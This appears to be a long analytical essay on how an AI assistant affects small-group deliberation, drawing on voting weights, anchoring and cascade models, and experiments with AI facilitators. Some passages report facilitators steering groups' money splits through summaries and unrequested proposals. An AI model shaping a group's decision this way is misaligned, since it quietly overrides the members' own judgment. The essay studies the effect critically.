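Now add an assistant that is right with probability 0.8, also independently. If yes and no were equally likely to begin with, the best way to combine the six views is to give each a weight of ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is its probability of being right, and take the side with more weight. A member's weight is ln 1.5, or 0.41, and the assistant's is ln 4, or 1.39, so the assistant counts for about 3.4 members. If four members oppose it and one agrees, the margin against it is three members and it still prevails. Only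 all five together can outweigh it. The committee is then right if the assistant is right and at least one member agrees, or if the assistant is wrong and all five members are right:

0.8(1 − 0.4⁵) + 0.2(0.6⁵) = 0.7918 + 0.0156 = 0.8074.

Following the assistant alone gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, so the members' own views add less than one percentage point. If the assistant were right more than 88.4 per cent of the time, their views would add nothing, because even five members who all disagreed with it could not outweigh it.

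An assistant that is right with probability 0.65 has a weight of 0.62, or about one and a half members. It can decide the matter when the members split three to two, but four members can overrule it. The committee is right if the assistant is right and at least two members are, or if the assistant is wrong and at least four members are right:

0.65(0.913) + 0.35(0.337) = 0.593 + 0.118 = 0.711.

Following this assistant gives 65 per cent, which is worse than ignoring it.

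| How the committee decides | Right if the assistant's accuracy is 80% | Right if it is 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Members vote without the assistant | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| Everyone follows the assistant | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| The assistant has one vote of six, with a coin toss for ties | 74.0% | 69.7% |
| The assistant prevails unless all five disagree | 80.7% | 67.1% |
| Best weighting of all six views | 80.7% | 71.1% |

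The case for deferring depends first on how accurate the assistant is on the question at hand, which may differ from its average accuracy on other questions. An assistant that knows a lot about bridges may know nothing about the repair that volunteers made last spring to the bridge the group is discussing.

It also depends on whether the members know how accurate the assistant is. If they believe it is right 80 per cent of the time but it is actually right 65 per cent of the time, they will follow it unless all five disagree with it. They will then be right 67.1 per cent of the time, which is worse than they would have done without it. Rastogi and colleagues put their workers in much the same position. Members also do worse if they underrate a good assistant. If they give an assistant that is right 80 per cent of the time one vote, the same as each member, they are right only 74 per cent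 of the time.

People are poor at judging an assistant's accuracy unless they are told whether its answers were right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI model that argued for an answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the always-right model 67 per cent of the time and the always-wrong model 21 per cent of the time. Without that feedback, they trusted the always-right model 38 per cent of the time and the always-wrong model 48 per cent of the time. A committee may wait months to find out whether the assistant was right about a bridge, and by then the committee may be using a different model.

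The last condition is that members still voice their own evidence. The best weighting works only if each member forms a view independently and states it after the assistant has spoken. If they all simply agree with the assistant, the committee does only as well as if it had followed the assistant, and loses 0.7 percentage points with the better assistant and 6.1 with the worse one. In *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, teams reasoned less after early advice, which suggests that this is a real danger.

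On these numbers alone, waiting looks like the safer rule, since the committee could collect five independent views, hear the assistant and then weight all six. Supporters of speaking first can reply that the example treats the assistant as one more voter, when its main use is to make the members better judges. Suppose it posts the surveyor's findings without a verdict, and this raises each member's chance of being right from 0.6 to 0.7 while leaving their errors independent. A simple majority is then right 83.7 per cent of the time, which is better than the best weighting of all six views, even with the better assistant. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a mistake in the survey would mislead all five members. But members can check a surveyor's finding more easily than a bare verdict, so an early assistant has good reason to give its sources and leave its conclusion for later.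 It can also help members share the facts they have, as the AI facilitator did in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026).

### Questions without a right answer

How much the town should care about its library compared with its park is a different kind of question from whether a bridge will last. Nobody can say that a member has a 0.6 probability of being right about it, so there is no basis for calculating a weight. A member may still change their mind partly because they learned something, such as how many people use the park. But if members learn nothing and still move towards the assistant's priorities, the assistant's accuracy on other questions cannot justify the move. Jannach and colleagues point out that members may disagree about what makes an outcome desirable, and that some may prefer a worse choice that avoids a quarrel.

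If an assistant has just been right about the bridge, people may think they should also defer to it about the library. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, tested advice on a question about values. Participants decided how much to donate after talking to an AI adviser, talking to another person or getting no advice. They judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, and the AI advisers stated an opinion more often. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that people can admire advice about values without acting on it. But the participants decided alone, and in a committee one member can quote the assistant against another.

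Defenders of speaking first can reply that most arguments about values also involve facts. The assistant can describe the committee's options and their consequences without ranking the library above the park. For instance, it can say that 48,000 pounds would replace the library roof, that a smaller sum might patch it for a few years, and that the footbridge will close without 25,000 pounds. It can add that the committee is free to save some of the money. To show members which priority leads to which budget, it can also propose one split for a committee that wants to serve the most people and another for one that wants to avoid larger repair bills later.

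This makes the assistant's influence easier to see, but doesn't remove it. If the assistant compares the three projects by cost per visitor, the comparison will favour a busy park over a quiet library even if every figure is correct. A defender of this view might have the assistant show several measures, or ask the members which ones they care about before calculating anything.

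## The view that the assistant should guide the discussion and leave the answer to the group

People who want the assistant to guide the discussion would have it ask what each member knows, summarise what the group has said, invite quiet members to contribute and question agreement that comes too quickly. In the town committee, only one member knows that the insurer will pay for the library roof, and supporters of this view think the most useful thing the assistant can do is get that member to speak. They would not let it propose how to divide the money, even at the end.

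Supporters of this view also want to protect members' own views, but they doubt that silence is enough. Five people can form their views independently and still spend the whole discussion on the library roof because it is the one thing they have all heard about. Decades of hidden-profile experiments have found that groups talk mostly about what everybody already knows. A facilitator can counter this tendency without knowing the answer. When there is no correct answer, members who reach their own decision can defend it as theirs.

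### A facilitator that did not know the right candidate

For *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova and colleagues asked 138 groups of three strangers to discuss three candidates for a professorship by text chat and choose the best one. Each candidate had ratings on ten attributes, such as teaching and publications. For each candidate, every member saw the same four ratings, plus two that nobody else saw. The researchers told participants that the right candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Candidate A had four and the others had three each, but only one of A's four was visible to everyone. Before the discussion, each member's own information pointed to a different candidate.

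A third of the groups had no facilitator. Another third had an AI facilitator that posted to the whole group, and in the rest each member had a private one. The facilitators never saw the ratings, so they could learn them only from what members wrote. The system decided when to speak as follows:

1. Every ten seconds, it checked the chat for new messages from members.
2. If there was one, the AI model GPT-5 read the conversation and scored three possible contributions from 0 to 100 for how much each would help at that moment. These were a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and a devil's advocate message, which challenges an emerging agreement.
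3. If no score was above 70, the facilitator stayed silent.
4. Otherwise, GPT-5 wrote the contribution with the highest score, in fewer than 75 words.
5. The system then checked the chat again. If anyone had written in the meantime, it discarded the message and started over with the updated conversation.

GPT-5's instructions listed what should raise or lower each score. A summary scored higher when members were discussing several things at once or repeating themselves. A nudge scored higher when someone had not spoken in the last eight to ten lines, or had spoken without naming any specific attribute. The devil's advocate scored higher when all three members agreed quickly without exploring alternatives. Every score fell if the facilitator had recently done the same thing or if the discussion had only just started, so the system was built to avoid speaking early.

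Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 per cent) voted unanimously for A. With a shared facilitator or private facilitators, 26 of 46 did in each case (56.5 per cent). The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009 for the two kinds of facilitator together), but its size is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 21 to 47 per cent without a facilitator and from 42 to 70 per cent with either kind.

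It is less clear why the facilitators helped. Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned an average of 2.3 of A's six private ratings, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. But groups with private facilitators did just as well as those with a shared one, even though they mentioned only 1.9, which was not a significant increase.

Some of the gain may have come from groups agreeing more often. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for A, and facilitated groups had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously, whether for A or someone else. Among groups where no more than one member had seen enough ratings to make A the clear winner, 45 per cent of the facilitated ones still voted unanimously for A, compared with 21 per cent of the others. In each of these unanimous groups, at least two members voted for A without having seen that A was best. They may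 have trusted a colleague who had, which worked well here but could also spread a mistake.

The shared facilitator's instructions also named the attributes that each member had private information about, so it could have asked the right person about teaching. The town committee's assistant would lack this advantage, since it would not know which member had spoken to the insurer. The facilitator's devil's advocate messages were also supposed to name a rival candidate and give strong reasons for choosing that person, which is closer to arguing for an option than to managing a discussion. At least one such message was seen by 76 per cent of participants with a shared facilitator. A stricter facilitator would have to ask the members to make the case for the rival themselves.

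### More facts but no better decisions

A larger experiment found that an AI facilitator can get people to share more information without improving their decisions. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, recruited 1,475 people, of whom 70 served as human facilitators and the rest formed 281 groups of five. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Thirty facts described the cities, and no member had more than half of them. Taken together, the facts favoured Eldoron, but each member's own facts favoured Myloria.

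Each group had either no help, a single written reminder to share information, a human facilitator, or an AI facilitator based on GPT-4o. The AI posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone tagged it. Both the AI and the human facilitators had instructions to make sure everyone was heard and to keep track of pros and cons. The human facilitators had no professional training. Professional facilitators typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day in the United States, so most committees will never have one.

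Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned an average of 2.9 more facts than groups without help (d = 0.61, the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread among groups). All five members contributed at least one new fact in 61 per cent of the AI's groups, compared with 39 per cent of groups without help. The AI probably achieved this by addressing people directly, which it did in 68 per cent of its messages, compared with 25 per cent for human facilitators. But only 23 per cent of the AI's groups chose Eldoron, compared with 31 per cent of groups without help and 30 per cent of groups with a human facilitator. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

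Many groups chose Myloria even though the points they mentioned favoured Eldoron, so a shortage of facts was not the main obstacle. If the groups had simply counted the good and bad points they mentioned, 63 per cent of those with the AI and 60 per cent of those without help would have chosen Eldoron. Their choice was also more closely related to what they said about Myloria than to what they said about Eldoron. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that people who arrived preferring Myloria kept paying more attention to it.

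The two experiments may have produced different results mainly because their groups' starting opinions differed. In the hiring task, one member of each group had information that favoured A from the beginning, and the members had to settle a disagreement. In the city task, all five members had information that favoured the same wrong city, so their first exchange of opinions would have looked like a consensus. The town committee is in this harder position, because nobody starts out favouring the park.

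The facilitators also behaved differently. The one in the hiring task questioned quick agreement and spoke only when it seemed useful. The one in the city task mainly collected information, on a fixed schedule, in messages that averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for the human facilitators. Some participants said the AI rushed them or interrupted the flow, and one felt singled out when it called on them.

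The hiring groups also had an explicit rule for finding the best candidate, whereas the city groups had to decide for themselves how much each fact mattered. A group that cared more about noise complaints than friendly residents might have had good reason to reject Eldoron, but would still have counted as wrong. The experiments also used different models and group sizes, so they cannot show which difference mattered. It would help to test the hiring task's facilitator in the city task, with and without its devil's advocate.

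### Private questions before the discussion

An assistant that speaks before anyone else has little to facilitate. There is nothing to summarise yet, no one has been unusually quiet, and the members have not agreed on anything it could question. Even the facilitator that posted every 90 seconds skipped its turn if nobody had written. An assistant can still ask people questions that help them prepare.

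Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested this with 1,173 people in the United States, in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed a contested policy, such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public. In about a third of the groups, each person first spent seven minutes in a private chat with an AI model. The model was to help them put their view into words, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. It could not argue for or against the policy, praise the person's opinion or write more than two or three sentences at a time. In another third, people answered similar questions alone in writing. The rest watched an unrelated video. All the groups then talked by text for ten minutes with no AI present.

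The researchers had an AI model score the messages on an established index of discussion quality, which includes how well people justify their claims and how they treat counterarguments. Groups that had talked to the AI scored higher than those that had watched the video (d = 0.31) or written alone (d = 0.27). The first effect means that about 62 per cent of the AI groups scored above the median video group. The benefit was mostly in groups whose members disagreed at the start. In groups where everyone was on the same side, the type of preparation made no measurable difference.

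Writing alone did not measurably improve the discussion, and it left people with more extreme opinions than the video did. This is a problem for supporters of waiting who rely on written first answers. But Li and colleagues measured how people argued, not whether they were right, and the groups had no decision to make. Gemma 4 both conducted the private chats and scored the discussions, so it may have favoured a style of argument that it had encouraged. However, the researchers checked its scores against a second model and against human readers on a sample of 108 messages, and found them reliable.

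The AI in this experiment spoke early, but unlike an assistant that opens a group chat with a proposal, it added no words of its own to the discussion. The members had no shared message to anchor on, and each arrived with an opinion in their own words. In the town committee, an assistant might privately ask each member what they know about the roof that isn't in the papers. The member who had spoken to the insurer would then have a reason to recall that conversation before the others began to argue.

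An AI's private questions can still influence people. During the AI chat, 30 per cent of participants changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23 per cent of those who wrote alone and 17 per cent of those who watched the video. But after the group discussion, people in all three conditions had moved about equally far from their initial ratings, and the direction of change did not differ between conditions. The AI seems to have led people to change their minds earlier without increasing the overall change.

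This is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only three policies and one carefully instructed model. The model was allowed to raise an opposing consideration itself, and if it raised the same one with every member, the group might mistake the resulting agreement for independent agreement. Members also can't see what it asked the others. In the earlier experiment with the voice assistant Lisa, a private talk about a tea ceremony shaped a pair's discussion in a similarly hidden way.

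### Helping a junior member disagree

Drawing out quiet members assumes that they can speak without risk. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied groups in which one member had reason to stay quiet. They put 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors' instructions favoured a safe option, and the junior's favoured a bolder one. The junior also believed that their own pay would be affected by the seniors' evaluation.

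Each group had one discussion without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, the AI regularly posted its own counterarguments to the majority view, phrased as gentle questions. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel, which was meant to let the junior disagree without anyone knowing that the objection came from a group member.

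Juniors rated the decision process 3.8 out of 7 without AI, 4.9 when the AI posted only its own counterarguments, and 2.9 when it could relay their messages. They also felt less safe expressing disagreement, rating their safety 3.2 out of 7 with the relay and 4.3 without AI. Some had watched the group dismiss their ideas because the ideas seemed to come from a machine. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

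These averages are rough because only 12 juniors used each version, but they suggest that hiding who holds a view can also reduce its influence. The counterarguments made the discussion more comfortable for juniors, yet across the experiment the final decision matched the seniors' preference about 80 per cent of the time. An assistant that invites disagreement may therefore make a junior member happier with the discussion without giving them more influence over the decision. In the town committee, the assistant would probably do better to ask the chair to wait until the others have spoken than to present a junior member's opinion as its own.

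### Guidance is not neutral

Critics object that an assistant can shape a decision without recommending one. A facilitator chooses which remarks to include in a summary, which member to call on and which agreement to question. Members may be less wary of these choices than of a proposal, because the facilitator appears to have no opinion.

The best evidence for this objection comes from a task much like the town committee's. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had groups of three discuss how to divide money between three charities from a list of nine. In each of three rounds, members privately chose a split, talked by text for five minutes and then privately chose again. The researchers donated 7,200 dollars according to the results.

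The first study, with 204 people, compared three AI models given only a brief instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. The second, with 675 people, compared discussions with no facilitator to discussions with one of two kinds of facilitator. One kind mainly summarised and was instructed not to suggest any figures. The other looked for problems such as uneven participation or hasty agreement, asked questions when it found them, and was instructed not to introduce ideas.

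Neither kind of facilitator raised agreement significantly more than having no facilitator. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose by 29 points without a facilitator, 32 with summaries and 26 with questions. There was little room for improvement, since more than half of the groups without a facilitator ended in perfect agreement. Facilitators did not make participation more equal either, and members wrote slightly fewer messages when one was present.

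Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But when they rated each round straight afterwards, they reported feeling no more heard, on average, with a facilitator than without one. In the first study, they also preferred the two models that wrote the most, each producing about five times as many words as the three people in the group combined. A committee that judges its assistant by how the meeting felt may therefore choose one that writes more without getting a fairer discussion.

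The facilitators did not change how much people agreed, but they may have affected how people divided the money. The average share given to the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning facilitator than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising facilitator. On the town committee's budget, 5.5 points would be 5,500 pounds.

### How a summary can become an anchor

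Parisi and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that facilitators often restated the splits members had suggested, including unusual ones. Suppose four members of the town committee would each give the library 30,000 pounds, and the fifth writes, "Maybe 80,000 for the library?" If nobody changes their mind, the average is 40,000. The assistant then writes, "We have one proposal so far, which is 80,000 for the library and 10,000 each for the park and the roads. How do the rest of you feel about that?"

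The assistant has made the figure more prominent without adding any evidence. It has also filled in the other two amounts, which makes a passing suggestion look like a finished plan, and asked everyone to respond to it. Most people would call the summary accurate, but it could still change the result. If it leads the other four to each move a quarter of the way towards 80,000, they will write 42,500 and the average will rise to 50,000, which gives the library an extra 10,000 pounds.

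One transcript shows how this might happen. Three people were dividing money between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. The first gave the orphans 20 per cent. Another gave them nothing but said, "I can definitely change." The facilitator summarised both splits, and the first person then offered to give everything to the animals too. The facilitator stated the 50, 50 and 0 split and asked each member in turn whether they were comfortable with it, and they all agreed. However, the facilitator had twice asked whether anyone wanted to keep something for the orphans, and all three members preferred animals to begin with, so they might have reached the same result on their own.

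In another transcript, a facilitator with only the brief instruction went further, offering three splits as "reasonable starting options" six seconds after the first member wrote "hi". One member replied "option b", and the facilitator averaged that choice with another member's figures to make its next proposal. An assistant whose job is to produce agreement may start suggesting answers unless its instructions rule this out.

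The evidence of steering is weaker than the evidence on agreement. Parisi and colleagues designed the study to measure agreement and describe the steering analysis as exploratory. With nine charities and two kinds of facilitator, there were 18 chances to find a shift, but the result for the Global Fund for Women (p < 0.001) would remain significant after correcting for that many tests. The comparison also used only the final splits. Groups with a facilitator might have started out less keen on that charity or been choosing between it and more popular ones. Random assignment makes large differences of this kind unlikely but does not rule them out.

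The explanation is also incomplete because it doesn't account for a consistent fall. If unusual proposals were too high as often as too low, repeating them would push some groups up and others down, and the average over many groups would stay about the same. For the average to fall, something else must also be true, such as unusual proposals being mostly low or facilitators repeating the low ones more often. Parisi and colleagues did find larger shifts for charities where people's allocations varied more, which fits their explanation. A direct test would give similar groups the same proposals and vary only whether the facilitator repeats them.

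### What defenders can change

Defenders of guidance can reply that discussions without a facilitator are not neutral either, since the chair or the most talkative member will decide what the group returns to. They can also suggest that the assistant summarise differently. It could post all five members' figures at once, as supporters of waiting suggest. In the example above, the group would then see the 80,000 pounds next to four proposals of 30,000 and could tell that it was unusual.

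Before then, the assistant could summarise reasons and leave out amounts. "Two of you mentioned the roof, and nobody has said anything about the roads yet" helps the group without giving it a number. The assistant should not complete a partial proposal or ask people one by one to accept a split. It could also let members correct a summary before anyone pins it. The summary still won't be fully neutral, because the assistant decides which remarks count as reasons, but members can see what it left out if the original messages are just above.

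The assistant also needs to be careful when it questions the group's agreement. If it always names the park as the alternative to the library, it is arguing for the park. It could instead ask for the best case for each option, including saving the money. When everyone starts with the same preference, as in the city task, collecting facts may not be enough. Alsobay and colleagues suggest alternating between sharing information and stopping to evaluate it, and using procedures such as ranking. The assistant could ask each member to rank the library, the park and the roads again after hearing the new facts, before anyone argues for their earlier choice.

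Defenders of this view also have to decide whether the assistant should send messages publicly or privately. Asking a quiet member in private avoids the embarrassment that some people felt in the city task. But participants in the hiring task rated the shared facilitator higher on seven of eight questions, and some who had private facilitators disliked that each member received different messages. The assistant could send its questions privately and tell the group that it did.

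The surveyor's report on the footbridge is a harder problem, because no member has read it, so asking members what they know won't bring it up. A strict facilitator would not mention it, but a more flexible one could ask, "Has anyone read the surveyor's report on the footbridge?" That question directs the committee's attention to the bridge without proposing anything, and it will probably lead the committee to spend more there, as it should. The facilitators in the hiring and city tasks never faced this choice, because the researchers gave them no facts that the members lacked.

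## Whether the first speaker decides what a small group concludes

The three views make different assumptions about how much a first message matters. If a committee recovers from a poor opening within a few minutes, an assistant can speak first without doing much harm. If the opening usually settles the outcome, even a question about the footbridge has a large influence. Philosophers and economists have built models in which a first speaker has that much influence over people who reason sensibly. Experiments show some of this behaviour, but less regularly than the models predict.

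### Five equals who meet halfway

*Anchoring in Deliberations* (Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2018) models a group that has to agree on a number. Each member starts with a private figure. The members announce their figures one at a time in a fixed order, and after each announcement everyone else adjusts their own figure. Once all have spoken, a new round begins.

How far listeners move depends on how reliable they think the speaker is. The model grades reliability as high, medium or low. Listeners move halfway to the speaker's figure if the speaker is in their own grade, three quarters of the way if the speaker is one grade above them, and one quarter if the speaker is one grade below. They adopt the figure outright if the speaker is two grades above them and ignore it if the speaker is two grades below. Members judge one another's reliability imperfectly at first and better in later rounds.

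Suppose the five members of the town committee regard one another as equals. The first to speak wants 60,000 pounds for the library and the other four each want 30,000, so the average is 36,000. After hearing the first speaker, the other four move to 45,000. Each announces that figure in turn, while the first speaker comes down towards them. They eventually agree on about 45,500 pounds. If the member who wanted 60,000 had spoken last, they would have agreed on about 31,000.

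When members treat each other as equals, each speaker has half the weight of the one before. With five members, the weights are in the ratio 16:8:4:2:1, so the first speaker accounts for 52 per cent of the final figure and the last for 3 per cent. Adding members barely reduces the first speaker's share, which never falls below half. An assistant that opened a discussion among fifty people who treated it as an equal would still account for about half of the final figure.

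This happens because only the first speaker announces an original opinion. The second speaker's 45,000 already includes half of the first speaker's 60,000, so people who move towards it count the first figure twice. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad call their agents boundedly rational, meaning that they follow sensible rules but have limited ability to calculate. A sharper listener who knew that the second speaker had moved halfway could undo the double counting by working out the second speaker's original figure, since 2 × 45,000 − 60,000 = 30,000.

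In this model, the problem would remain if members wrote down their figures and then read them out in turn. If listeners still moved halfway towards each figure they heard, the last one would make up half of what they believed, and the advantage would pass to the last speaker. Members would have to reveal their figures at the same time to avoid this.

The first speaker's advantage also shows up in simulations where members differ in reliability. When Hartmann and Rafiee Rad moved a highly reliable member from first place to the middle or the end, the group became much less likely to finish closest to that member's original figure. Some first speakers had disproportionate influence even though everyone else was more reliable, but this influence shrank when listeners could judge reliability more finely. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad searched the literature and found no established empirical evidence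 for the effect. Their model offers an explanation of how order could matter, but experiments are needed to measure how much it does.

### Speaking first compared with being influential

Committees often rank options instead of settling on a number. Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, simulated groups of 3 to 99 members who ranked three options, as the town committee might rank the library, the park and the roads. Each member started with a random ranking, with ties allowed. When someone announced a ranking, each listener switched to the ranking that minimised

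w × (distance from the speaker's ranking)² + (1 − w) × (distance from the listener's own ranking)²,

where w is the speaker's social influence, a random number between 0 and 1 that was the same for all listeners. Listeners ignored a speaker whose w was 0 and copied one whose w was 1. After a few rounds, majority votes between each pair of options produced the group's ranking.

The researchers then measured how far the group's ranking was from each member's original one, as a percentage of the greatest possible distance. Speaking first reduced a member's distance by an average of 21.7 percentage points, while having the most influence in the group reduced it by only 2.4. When the members' starting views were one standard deviation more alike, everyone's distance fell by only 0.9 points. Speaking first reduced the distance by almost the same amount whether nobody else shared the speaker's ranking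 (21.5 points) or a tenth of the group did (21.8 points).

Those averages mostly reflect large groups, but the town committee is small. In groups of three, the outcome was closest to the most influential member's ranking in 63.6 per cent of runs and to the first speaker's in 54 per cent, counting ties. In groups of seven, it was closest to the most influential member's ranking in only 32.2 per cent of runs, less often than to the first speaker's. Going first did not help speakers who had no influence. But in groups of 23 or more, a first speaker who also had the most influence always got exactly the ranking they started with. An assistant would be in that position if it spoke first in a large group whose members thought it better informed than anyone else.

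The first speaker's advantage fell from 21.7 points to 4.7 when members gave their own ranking at least as much weight as the speaker's. The advantage also shrank quickly for later speakers. In groups of 51, the second speaker had an advantage of 10.5 points over the last, the third 4.8 and the fourth 1.5. From the fifth speaker on, position made no difference. On these figures, an assistant in a large group would lose its advantage if it waited for only four people to speak.

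Rafiee Rad and colleagues doubt that people could consider everyone's ranking at once, especially in a large group. This is less of a problem in a group chat, where an assistant could post five rankings side by side. They also suggest splitting the group into smaller ones, so that each first speaker influences fewer people. That would not help if the same assistant spoke first in every small group.

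Neither model includes reasons that listeners can examine. Rafiee Rad and colleagues expect that early reasons would also carry extra weight, but they have not tested this. The stepladder experiments cast some doubt on that expectation, because going first brought no significant advantage. Later speakers in those experiments announced their original opinions, which they never do in the models.

### How a run of agreement begins

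A first speaker can also prevail when people choose between options and nobody compromises. In Banerjee (1992), *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, 100 people choose in turn between two restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51 per cent chance of being better, and each person has a private hint. The hints are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour B. The one person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes there. The second person realises that the first had a hint for A, which cancels her own hint for B, so she relies on the 51 per cent and also chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her hint was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did, as does everyone after, and all 100 people end up in A.

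A person who ignores her own hint to follow those before her loses nothing, but everyone after her loses the use of that hint. Banerjee calls this harm a herd externality. In a large enough group, people would do better on average if the first few had to choose without seeing anyone else's choice. Supporters of waiting propose something close to this when they ask for private first answers.

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) calculated how often such a run of agreement is wrong. Suppose eleven people say in turn whether the town's footbridge is safe, with yes and no equally likely at the start. Each person has private evidence that is right two times in three, and follows it whenever the evidence for yes and no is equally strong.

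1. The first person says what their own evidence suggests.
2. The second person does the same. If their evidence agrees with the first answer, they repeat it. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence balance, so they follow their own and give the opposite answer.
3. If the first two agreed, the third person follows them even against their own evidence, because two pieces outweigh one. Everyone afterwards does the same, for the same reason.
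4. If the first two disagreed, their answers cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

The first two people are both right with probability 4/9, both wrong with probability 1/9, and divided with probability 4/9. Since a division only restarts the process, the eventual cascade is wrong with probability

(1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5.

If the eleven voted in secret instead, the majority would be wrong about 12 per cent of the time. The group's answer agrees with the first speaker 78 per cent of the time when people answer aloud, compared with 69 per cent for any given person in the secret vote. The first speaker therefore has an advantage but does not always prevail.

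Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that people toss a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced. The second person therefore sometimes repeats the first answer against their own evidence, and the cascade is wrong 28.6 per cent of the time.

For a group as small as the town committee, answering aloud reduces accuracy only slightly. A group of five is wrong 22.6 per cent of the time if members answer in turn and 21.0 per cent if they vote in secret. The gap widens with size, because answers in a cascade reflect only the first few people's evidence, while a secret vote draws on everyone's. With fifty-one people, the error rates are 20 per cent when answering in turn and 0.7 per cent when voting in secret.

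However, the five would all give the same answer 56 per cent of the time if they answered in turn, compared with 14 per cent in a secret vote. Unanimity when they answer in turn is therefore not strong evidence that the bridge is safe.

### A first speaker who seems to know more

In the bridge example, a cascade needs two matching answers to start, but a first speaker whom the others believe to be more accurate can start one alone. Suppose the assistant answers first and is right four times in five. Its answer gives the next member odds of 4 to 1 in favour. If that member's own evidence points the other way at 2 to 1, the combined odds still favour the assistant's answer by 2 to 1, so the member agrees. The member after that knows this colleague would have agreed whatever their own evidence showed, so the agreement adds no evidence and the calculation is the same. Everyone therefore follows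 the assistant, and the group is right exactly as often as the assistant is.

The members could instead vote in secret and then take the assistant's answer into account. An assistant this accurate should count as two members' votes under the weighting used earlier for the footbridge.

| How the group decides | Wrong with five members | Wrong with eleven members |
|---|---|---|
| Members answer aloud in turn, without the assistant | 22.6% | 20.2% |
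| Members vote in secret, without the assistant | 21.0% | 12.2% |
| The assistant answers first and everyone follows | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Members vote in secret, then count the assistant as two votes | 14.4% | 8.9% |

A group of five does slightly better when it hears the assistant first than when it has no assistant, but a group of eleven that hears the assistant first does much worse than it would with a secret vote. Groups of both sizes do best if the assistant waits to speak, because the members' evidence is then already on record.

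The assistant does not have to be much more accurate than the members to have this effect. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that everyone will follow the first person if they know that person's evidence is even slightly better than their own. Members will also all follow an assistant they overrate, because they act on how good they believe its evidence is.

Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it may be better for the least accurate people to decide first and the most accurate last. A well-informed person who comes late is more likely to rely on their own evidence, so they can break a mistaken cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues doubted that this order would arise by itself, because the best-informed person usually has the least reason to delay. A team that uses an AI assistant, however, can tell it to go last.

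Their results also partly support speaking at the start. Strong public evidence is likely to help everyone, even before the first decision. Weak public evidence at that stage can leave some people worse off, because it can make the early decisions less informative to those who follow. Once a cascade has begun, any new public evidence is welcome, since people have stopped learning from one another. The surveyor's report on the footbridge is probably strong enough to post immediately. A vague impression that the bridge looks old is better left until members have answered.

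Late evidence can be effective because a cascade rests on the evidence of the first few people, however many have joined since, and this makes it fragile. If nine people have approved spending nothing on the bridge, one engineer's photograph of a cracked beam may be enough to make them reconsider.

### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in 1997 with groups of six. The experimenters secretly chose one of two urns, one holding two light balls and a dark one, the other two dark balls and a light one. Each person privately saw one ball from the chosen urn, which indicated the right urn two times in three, and then guessed aloud which urn it was. The theory predicted cascades in the 56 rounds where earlier guesses gave people reason to ignore their own ball, and cascades formed in 41 of them.

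Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the result and extended the experiment to majority rule and to a rule that rewarded people for matching others' reports. They saw substantial cascades when they rewarded conformity. Members of a real committee may have a similar incentive if they want to stay on good terms with the chair.

A mock jury is more like a committee meeting. In the 1980s, James Davis and colleagues ran six-person mock juries that were evenly divided over the verdict and had the jurors vote aloud one at a time. Jurors who voted after a run of identical votes sometimes gave up their own verdict. Unlike the people with the urns, the jurors had all heard the same case, so a run of guilty votes showed only how others had interpreted it. This suggests that some jurors gave in to social pressure, though a juror may also reasonably doubt a verdict after three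 colleagues reject it.

In these experiments, people announce a guess or a vote and nobody can ask them why, so most of what happens in a discussion is missing. The results show that early choices can influence later ones, but they probably overstate the effect in a committee whose members explain their choices.

### Whether seeing others' answers harms accuracy

Supporters of waiting often cite *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011). The researchers put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them six factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The students answered each question five times. Between answers they saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers or nothing, depending on the question. They were paid only for accuracy, so nobody gained by conforming.

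When the students could see other answers, their own became much more alike. The correct answer also ended up nearer the edge of the range of their answers, so an outsider who consulted the group would have had a worse idea of what it was. The students grew more confident without a matching gain in accuracy. But the error of the group's combined answer fell slightly, particularly when students saw the average.

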